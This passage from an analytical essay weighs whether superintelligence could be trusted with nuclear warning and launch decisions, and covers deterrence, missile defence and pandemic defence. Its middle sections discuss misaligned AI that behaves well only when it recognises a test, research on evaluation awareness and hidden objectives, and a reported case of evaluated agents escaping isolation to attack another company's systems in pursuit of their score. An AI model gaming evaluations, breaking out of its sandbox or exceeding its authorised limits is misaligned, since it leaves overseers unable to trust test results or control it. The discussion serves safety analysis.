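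The figures depend heavily on how likely an attack is. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, false alarms have to fall to one in 100,000 years for the same 99% confidence. If the chance of attack in a particular week of a crisis is 5%, however, an alarm from the original system, with its one false alarm in ten years, is about 96% likely to be real. Nobody can measure that chance, and leaders who overestimate it will believe a false alarm when they are most ready to act on it.

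A superintelligence could weigh the number of missiles, their direction and what the rival government was doing, rather than treat an alarm as a simple yes or no. It could dismiss most false alarms before any leader heard of them, but the same arithmetic would apply to its final judgement.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

False alarms in the Cold War were far more frequent than one every ten years. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written for the US Senate, reported that American command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America in the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. Four of these incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None was an attack, and no incident reached the last stage, a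 conference with the president. At the attack rate in the example above, the chance that a threat assessment conference concerned a real attack would have been about 1 in 270.

The causes had little in common. In October 1979, a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine during a training exercise, and the projected path of one of them looked unusual. The sensors detected the launch correctly, but it was hard to work out what it meant.

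On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got onto the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. According to a posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

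A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, saw two missiles on its screen and then, 18 seconds later, many more. Its bomber crews started their engines. NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending out.

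President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a phone call in the middle of the night reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. He was a minute away from ringing Carter when he learned in another call that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980.

Staff at the command posts recognised the June alarm as false within minutes. Hart and Goldwater explain that the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers didn't develop as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. Their report concludes that people corrected the machine's error, as they were supposed to. These clues were easy to spot, but a mistaken AI system might send every command post the same detailed and plausible assessment, with no sign of a fault.

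The procedures also continued after everyone had stopped believing the data. A duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to formally end the incident, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

Finding the fault was difficult too. NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration for three days until the error came back on 6 June, but the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that engineers couldn't get the suspected chip to fail again in tests. NORAD then changed the message format and added checks on outgoing messages. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, thought in 1981 that such changes should prevent a repeat. A few years later, GAO told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events were still occurring. Repairing a known fault gives little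 evidence about whether there are others nobody has found yet.

### What testing can establish

Testing can give only limited confidence that software is reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that if an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again. For that observer, a warning system that has run for ten years without failing has a 50% chance of getting through the next ten. An observer can be more confident only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief also needs evidence.

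The second paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system against a common aviation standard. The standard allows at most a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

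Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, increasing the average time between failures by a factor of about 3.6 took almost 12 times as much testing. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

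Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves make an exception for systems that rarely get new inputs and can be tested quickly. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test could meet the one in a billion standard after 16 days of testing. A superintelligence advising on nuclear war is somewhat similar, since a president might need its judgement only once in several years. But the tester also has to know whether each answer is right, which is often impossible with advice about a crisis, though easy with a flight computer's output.

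Simulation could provide the necessary testing time. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 30,000 system-years of testing in 11 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but argue that the doubt then shifts to the test itself, particularly whether the simulation and the method of marking the answers can be trusted. A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. The designers of the Soviet satellites had not allowed for the reflected sunlight that probably caused the alarm Petrov dismissed.

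Defenders of delegation can fairly point out that nobody has shown the present system to be reliable either. The world has gone about 80 years without a mistaken nuclear launch, but by the rule used in the table, this shows with 95% confidence only that such launches happen less often than once in about 27 years. Human control does have a real, if short, record, and historians have studied its failures. A new system would start with no record and no failures to study, so its supporters would still need to show that it is at least as reliable as people.

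### Why nuclear crises are harder to test than aircraft

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that a claim that a system is dependable has to state in what respects and under what conditions. Aircraft designers can describe the conditions of flight quite well, but nobody can describe the conditions of the next nuclear crisis as well.

There are very few past nuclear crises to learn from. Messmer notes that each crisis also depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, so a system trained on other kinds of crisis may misread the signals in a nuclear one. Most of the data come from peacetime. During a crisis, submarines leave port, leaders move to bunkers and communications change, and a system trained only on peacetime data might mistake these changes for preparations for attack.

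Conditions also change between crises. A rival may deploy new missiles or change its leader, and it will probably behave differently once it knows that a superintelligence is watching it. Using the system therefore makes some of the evidence about the rival out of date. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not infer a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another. A superintelligence might adapt to new situations far better than the programs they had in mind, but to show this a tester would have to create realistic situations that were new to it.

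The arithmetic above assumes that failures come at random, but an enemy would look for them. If one situation in a billion fools the system, random testing will almost certainly never find it, but an enemy with a stolen copy might find it and save it for an attack. SIPRI warned in 2019 that a simple trick on a sensor could defeat AI systems. AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese war games have prepared for battles in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other's AI perceives. Deception could also hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the crews who handled the 1980 alarms so well could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

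A very strong system can have a hidden weakness, as the game of Go shows. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, which plays better than any person. Their program was poor at Go in general but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by setting up a pattern that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the technique and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without the flaw becoming obvious. A superintelligence would be much less narrow than a Go program and might realise that someone was tricking it, but its opponent might also have a superintelligence.

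### Systems that recognise a test

Besides failing by accident or because an enemy tricks it, a misaligned system could fail on purpose, and tests are particularly weak evidence about whether it will. During a test, it has nothing to gain by pursuing a goal its overseers don't share, and it may lose a great deal if they notice and retrain it. Once it has real authority over weapons, it could gain much more, and its overseers may be unable to correct it.

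Good test results are weaker evidence of alignment when a system is better at recognising tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and that a misaligned system misbehaves only when it fails to recognise a test. If it fails to recognise one test in 100, then 300 clean tests reduce the chance of misalignment to about 0.5%. If it fails to recognise only one in 10,000, the same 300 clean tests reduce the chance to just 9.7%.

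Existing models can already tell tests from real use to some extent. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model could have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

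Models also seem to behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model remarked more often that it might be in a test, and models misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. These results do not show that present models have secret long-term plans, and an honest system would also recognise a badly disguised test.

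In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

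That motive is fairly mundane and doesn't suggest that the agents wanted power, but it does suggest that a system can pursue a high score far beyond the limits its operators meant to set. The delay in identifying the source is also worrying. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. In nuclear command, operators might have only minutes to notice something similar.

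OpenAI later shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The tests found this problem before the public had the model. A clean result from its successor would be hard to interpret, because further training might have removed the tendency or might have taught the model to keep within its limits only when it seemed to be under test.

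Overseers could distinguish these possibilities more easily if they could follow a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or other AI systems can check it for signs of a bad plan. But OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor. Written reasoning was never a complete record of what happens inside a model, but losing part of it would remove one of the few kinds of evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour alone.

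### Checking an adviser who knows more

People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves, such as a mathematical proof. Strategic advice is harder to check, because even the outcome may never show whether the advice was good. If a superintelligence recommends putting bombers on alert and no attack follows, the alert may have deterred one, or no attack may have been planned. Researchers have proposed several ways to check such a system without waiting for the outcome.

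#### Looking inside the system

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

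This is encouraging, because inspecting the model revealed an objective that conversation had not. But the teams were looking for an objective that was definitely there, and the model was much less capable than a superintelligence. Interpretability could show that a system has a particular bad goal, and might reveal that it is treating a real crisis as a test or the reverse, but it can't yet show that a system has no bad goals.

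Automatic lie detectors could also produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. A detector might catch 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, only about 1% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. Overseers would need time to investigate the false alarms, and they might learn to ignore the warnings.

#### Setting systems against each other

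In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each debater would have a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge could check that step without having to follow everything. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with judges who answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

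In that experiment, the debaters could quote the story and the judges could rely on the quotations. A president has no such text to settle what a rival leader intends. A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long that its opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. And the systems may share a blind spot. Littlewood and Strigini found this problem in software written by separate teams, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

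Two systems can be much more likely to err together if they find the same questions hard. If each errs on 1% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in 10,000. If instead 1% of questions are hard, and each system errs on half of those and on 0.5% of the rest, each still errs on about 1% of questions overall, but both are wrong on about one in 400. Debate between systems could therefore establish that a particular claim is false or that a plan has a weakness, but their agreement establishes much less than it seems to. Debate would probably be more useful for examining war plans in peacetime than for a decision that must be made in six minutes.

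#### Proving narrow properties

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software has a certain property, which avoids the need for endless tests. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought such proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where this had happened yet. Gerwin Klein and colleagues came much closer in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), which proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification.

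A proof applies to a formal description of a system, which the real equipment may not match. The proof can also contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Future AI might make proofs much easier to produce, but people would still have to state precisely what they wanted to prove, and no one can write a formal definition of wise advice in a nuclear crisis.

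Engineers could more realistically prove something about the equipment around a superintelligence than about the superintelligence itself. For example, they might prove that the software controlling a launch circuit never sends an order without valid codes from two officers. The proof would hold whatever the superintelligence's goals were, as long as the hardware behaved as described. It would not stop the superintelligence from persuading the officers to enter their codes.

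#### Building up a track record

A government could also extend the system's role in stages. At first, the superintelligence would assess warnings alongside the human crews but have no authority, and officials would compare its conclusions with what turned out to be true. With about 100 possible threats a year, as in 1979 and 1980, the record would grow quite quickly. Three years without a false threat assessment would show, at 95% confidence, that the system produced fewer than one a year on average. The American command posts held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, so this would be an improvement and a good reason to let the system advise the crews.

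The record would be much thinner for the decisions that matter most. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method from its past successes. If it has succeeded in all of n attempts and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

A system that had handled 12 serious crises well would have a 93% chance of handling the next one well. Reaching 99% would take 98 crises, far more than the nuclear age has produced. There is also no small-scale version of a nuclear launch to test a system on. A misaligned system might behave perfectly at every earlier stage in order to reach the last one.

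Staged delegation can therefore establish that a system is good at frequent tasks whose results people can check, such as telling a satellite fault from a missile. That evidence applies only to the version that produced it. A new version may share most of its design with the old one, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, or how much of the old program's record should count for the new one. AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so armed forces that wanted a three-year record would have to keep an outdated system in service or start most of the record again with each replacement.

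## Whether superintelligent defence would make nuclear war less likely

Superintelligence could change the risk of nuclear war even if no government gave it a role in launch decisions. It might design sensors, cyberweapons and missile defences that protect the state that owns them but could also remove a rival's ability to retaliate.

### Why a shield can be a threat

A state with a perfect missile shield could attack a nuclear-armed rival without fearing retaliation, so the rival would lose its deterrent as soon as the shield worked. Promises to use the shield only for defence would not help much, because governments change. In 1967, when the American defence secretary Robert McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. The Soviet government later accepted McNamara's view. A 1972 treaty limited each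 country to two defended sites, later reduced to one, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

A partial shield also gives its owner a reason to strike first. Suppose state B has 600 warheads and state A could destroy 90% of them in a surprise attack. The table shows how many warheads would land on A.

| Share of warheads A's shield stops | B strikes first with 600 | B retaliates with the surviving 60 |
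|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 60 |
| 50% | 300 | 30 |
| 90% | 60 | 6 |
| 99% | 6 | Fewer than 1 |

With a 90% shield, A would suffer 60 nuclear explosions if B fired its 600 warheads first, and six if A fired first and left B with 60 warheads. In a crisis, both governments would know this, and B would have a strong reason to fire before it lost its missiles. The gap might be wider, since 600 warheads could exhaust A's interceptors and 60 might not.

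Strategists disagree about whether six explosions would still deter A. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the dispute on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough, because no political gain is worth losing several cities. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. B can't be sure which view a future American president would hold.

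### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons first, disabling the command system, and intercepting the missiles. They think deterrence will probably survive all three.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and the ocean distorts that sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that two built to carry nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could combine clues that are too faint to use separately, such as sonar echoes, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and slight wakes that satellite radar might pick up. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine it found.

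Winter-Levy doubts that this would expose a whole fleet. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't stay out for long. The other side could jam the sensors or use underwater recordings of submarine sounds as decoys. Russia and China also keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can protect them. The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it never tracked them well enough to destroy them all at once.

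An attacker needs to find every submarine at the same time. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. Winter-Levy estimates that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, though submarines usually carry fewer. The calculation treats the ten attempts as independent, so the result could be too low if a new kind of sensor exposed the whole fleet, or too high if a trick that fooled the sensor protected it.

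The opposing case is that these obstacles are mostly financial. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make large constellations of radar and laser satellites affordable, and says that some lasers can detect submarines 200 metres down in clear weather. That depth seems optimistic, since the lasers that map the seabed from aircraft seldom reach much beyond 70 metres even in very clear water. A brief sighting also goes out of date quickly, because a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres after an hour and 9,700 after six. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could track submarines continuously.

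Mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China drive around on large trucks, are more exposed. AI is already good at tasks like recognising a truck in millions of satellite images, and China's public parades of its launchers provide pictures to train on. Satellite radar also works at night and through cloud, when launchers have traditionally moved. But a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be 25 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived. Russia and China can also use tunnels, netting and dummy trucks, or shoot down satellites in a crisis.

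Dummy trucks are one form of deception. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues that AI may improve deception at least as much as detection and become what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine". If both sides had similar AI, the hider might keep its advantage.

### Disabling command and control

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some states' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and better targeting would not change that. Winter-Levy therefore considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, but sees several obstacles:

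- Nuclear networks are probably among a state's best protected, with backups that use different software or none at all.
- An attacker would need to stay inside a network for a long time, and a victim who discovered the intrusion might think that a nuclear attack was coming.
- Nobody can rehearse the attack on the real network, and a simulated copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

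A cyberattack might still delay retaliation. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system, but could confuse its operators or make them doubt what they see. Missiles from a submarine near the coast arrive so quickly that a few minutes of doubt might prevent a launch on warning. But a cyberattack would not stop a British submarine commander from acting on a letter of last resort.

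### Intercepting missiles

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them. AI could help with tracking and with recognising decoys, and might design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what enemy decoys look like from the enemy's tests, and Winter-Levy points out that a rival who knows it is being watched can stage misleading tests. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into the country. In 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in.

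The United States is already trying to build a national shield, Golden Dome, with planned interceptors in orbit. In 2025, Trump put its cost at $175 billion. Winter-Levy gave a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. These estimates are so far apart that they probably describe different systems, and neither is evidence that a shield against a large arsenal would work.

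Cost has usually favoured the attacker. In an example from Pimpale, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the attacker had no such AI, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork.

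Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller reduction. At the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the cost of making and launching the products by roughly 70% to 80%. This may be possible, because these costs include engineers' wages and expensive components. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

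Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. If one in 1,000 is close enough to a launch site, the defender needs 1,000 more interceptors for each extra missile fired from there at the same time. At $100,000 each, those would cost $100 million. A real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, which narrows the cost gap, but the attacker can also add cheap decoys.

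### Whether superintelligence would overcome the obstacles

A superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of, so the difficulties with known methods can't settle the question. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend sabotage as a deterrent, think the speed at which a state with superhuman scientists could develop and field new weapons matters more than any particular weapon.

Speed is also the main uncertainty for Winter-Levy and Lalwani. If AI advances faster than rivals can adapt their forces, they expect dangerous periods in which second-strike forces are vulnerable. Rivals would notice a state filling the sea with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice software that suddenly made better use of data the state already had.

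Even then, a president would have to act on a capability that nobody could test. She would be firing hundreds of nuclear weapons because a superintelligence claimed to have found every target. Since she could not confirm that claim, relying on it would be unsafe even if it were true. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects such restraint to weaken, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to perhaps tens of thousands.

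On present evidence, deterrence looks likely to survive gradual progress in AI, especially for states with good submarines. It looks much less safe if one state gains a large lead within months. A state able to disarm its rival could also benefit without attacking, by making demands that the rival would be afraid to refuse.

### The danger of the transition

States may act on the fear of losing their deterrent long before anyone can take it away. They could build more warheads, rely more on launch on warning or give launch authority to lower-ranking officers, and each of these makes an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states confident in their second strike to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, see a similar danger if deterrence is not going to survive, because states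 would take large risks to preserve it.

The largest risk would be a preventive attack. The rising state can't credibly promise to hold back once it is dominant, which is the commitment problem that Fearon describes. Suppose a government counts nuclear war as a loss of 100 and permanent domination by its rival as a loss of 60. It could destroy the rival's AI programme now, with a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war. The expected loss from attacking is 30, so attacking looks better than waiting if the chance that waiting leads to domination is above 50%.

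Nobody would know q, and governments have overestimated their rivals before. In the 1950s, Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but neither existed. AI Frontiers notes that AI is harder to assess than bombers, which spies can count, and that many leaders think a state that falls behind in AI may never catch up. Both this difficulty and this belief make a high estimate of q more likely.

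In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, and that faster development could therefore improve stability. A shorter period would give governments fewer chances to misjudge each other. It would also leave them less time to make submarines quieter or repair command networks, so shortening the period would help only if it then became clear that deterrence still worked.

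### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states could use the threat of sabotage to keep one another from seizing dominance through AI. They reason that a state would threaten every other state's survival if it had sole control of a superintelligence, or if it built one and lost control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to success, and a government that expected this would have less reason to try.

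Sabotage could escalate from covert interference in a training run to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such sabotage is feasible now. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat, security at most AI laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They want governments to agree on what would provoke each level of sabotage. Their clearest red line is "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated self-improvement.

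MAIM threatens only to stop a project before it succeeds, which is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear punishment for an attack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 90 and the state loses only 10 if it is sabotaged. By the deterrence formula used earlier for nuclear retaliation, the chance of sabotage must exceed 90/(90 + 10), or 90%, to deter the bid. With nuclear retaliation, the gain was 10 and the loss was 90, so a 10% chance was enough.

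Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all demands for inspection, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race, and if the project were too well protected to sabotage, war might be the only way to stop it.

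MAIM also requires states to know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that rivals must be able to detect some level of progress in time to stop what follows. Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms. David Abecassis thinks that recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. If Abecassis is right, a cautious government would have to attack on much weaker evidence.

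Critics also fear that bad intelligence would lead to attacks on harmless projects, and that attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries these risks, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would consider sabotage anyway. But a policy that treats sabotage as normal could make leaders more willing to try it, and a state whose territory was bombed might not see the attack as limited.

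Others would rather reduce the fear that drives states to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance, and greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever its rivals' AI can do, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. A state can start building resilience without its rivals' cooperation, and better-protected submarines and command networks would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

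### Shared warning, verification and joint defences

Rivals could use some of the same technology to make each other safer. Warnings of missile launches are probably the easiest thing to share. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with American ones in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. The two countries agreed later that year to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never began work. A superintelligence with access to both sides' sensors might explain a strange launch within seconds, though shared warning would do little about a deliberate attack. Each state would still need its own sensors to check the shared data, since an attacker could falsify the data it supplied to hide a real launch, and both would have to keep sharing during a crisis.

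AI could also make limits on weapons easier to verify. Suppose a state has hidden missiles at five of 100 possible sites. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. If AI analysis of satellite images narrows the search to 40 sites that include all five, 20 visits give about a 98% chance. But a system able to find every hidden missile could also guide an attack on them. A treaty would therefore have to let inspectors confirm the number of missiles without continuously revealing where the missiles are. The START treaty of 1991 did something similar by letting each side ask the other to display some of its mobile launchers in the open, where satellites could see them.

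Pimpale doubts that the state with the best AI would accept such limits, because arms-control treaties have worked only when both sides gave something up. The leading state would still gain from a treaty if it stopped rivals from attacking its data centres or putting their missiles on higher alert. To agree, it would have to believe that its rivals might do these things and that a treaty would stop them.

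Joint missile defences would be the hardest to arrange. Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned shield with the Soviet Union, but when he repeated the offer at Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. Both shields would need to be ready at about the same time, with neither government having a secret way to switch off the other's. Reducing the number of missiles would also help, because a shield is more reliable against a small attack than a large one, and neither side could then gain much by building a few more missiles.

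The effect of a shield also depends on what it protects. If defences around state B's missile bases cut its losses in a surprise attack from 90% to 50%, it would have 300 warheads left instead of 60. That would make retaliation more certain and give B less reason to fire early, provided the interceptors' range was too short to defend its cities. A small joint shield against accidental launches could also be safe for two states with thousands of warheads each. China has far fewer and might see an American and Russian shield as a threat to its own deterrent, so it would probably have to be a partner from the start.

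## What superintelligence could do about pandemics, climate change and natural hazards

How much a superintelligence could reduce the threats from pandemics, climate change and natural hazards depends on what limits protection against them. People may not know what would work, factories may not be able to make enough of it, it may not reach the people who need it, or governments may not agree to act together. A superintelligence could address a lack of knowledge directly, and could help with production and deployment by making protective measures cheaper or simpler, but agreement also depends on what governments want.

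### Defences against engineered pandemics

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, spotting an outbreak 30 days sooner means acting when there are about a thousandth as many cases (ten doublings multiply cases by 1,024). Doctors might miss the start of a deliberate outbreak if the virus had a long latency, as Bostrom feared someone would design, because it could spread widely before many people fell ill. Laboratories can also look for outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in sewage. AI could pick out sequences that are unfamiliar or spreading fast, and a superintelligence would probably do this very well. Governments would still have to pay for sampling in many cities, and a government that feared travel bans might hide the results.

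Vaccine design is already fast. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about 340 days after the sequence appeared, so designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. A superintelligence might shorten those stages by predicting side effects well enough for regulators to accept smaller trials, or by designing vaccines that ordinary factories could make. It might do more good by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses before any outbreak. Bostrom warns, however, that defence may not always keep pace with offence.

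Physical protection works even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Respirators, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps all reduce the spread of airborne disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once these measures block more than

1 − 1/R

of transmission. That is 67% if R is 3 and 90% if R is 10. Two independent measures that each block 70% would together block 91%. Engineers already know how to make most of this equipment, so the bottlenecks are production and deployment. A superintelligence could design a cheaper and more comfortable respirator, but somebody would have to make billions of them in advance and persuade people to wear them.

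### What AI offers attackers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with a virus that doesn't cause disease. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

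Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with AI having done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

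Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned beforehand, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

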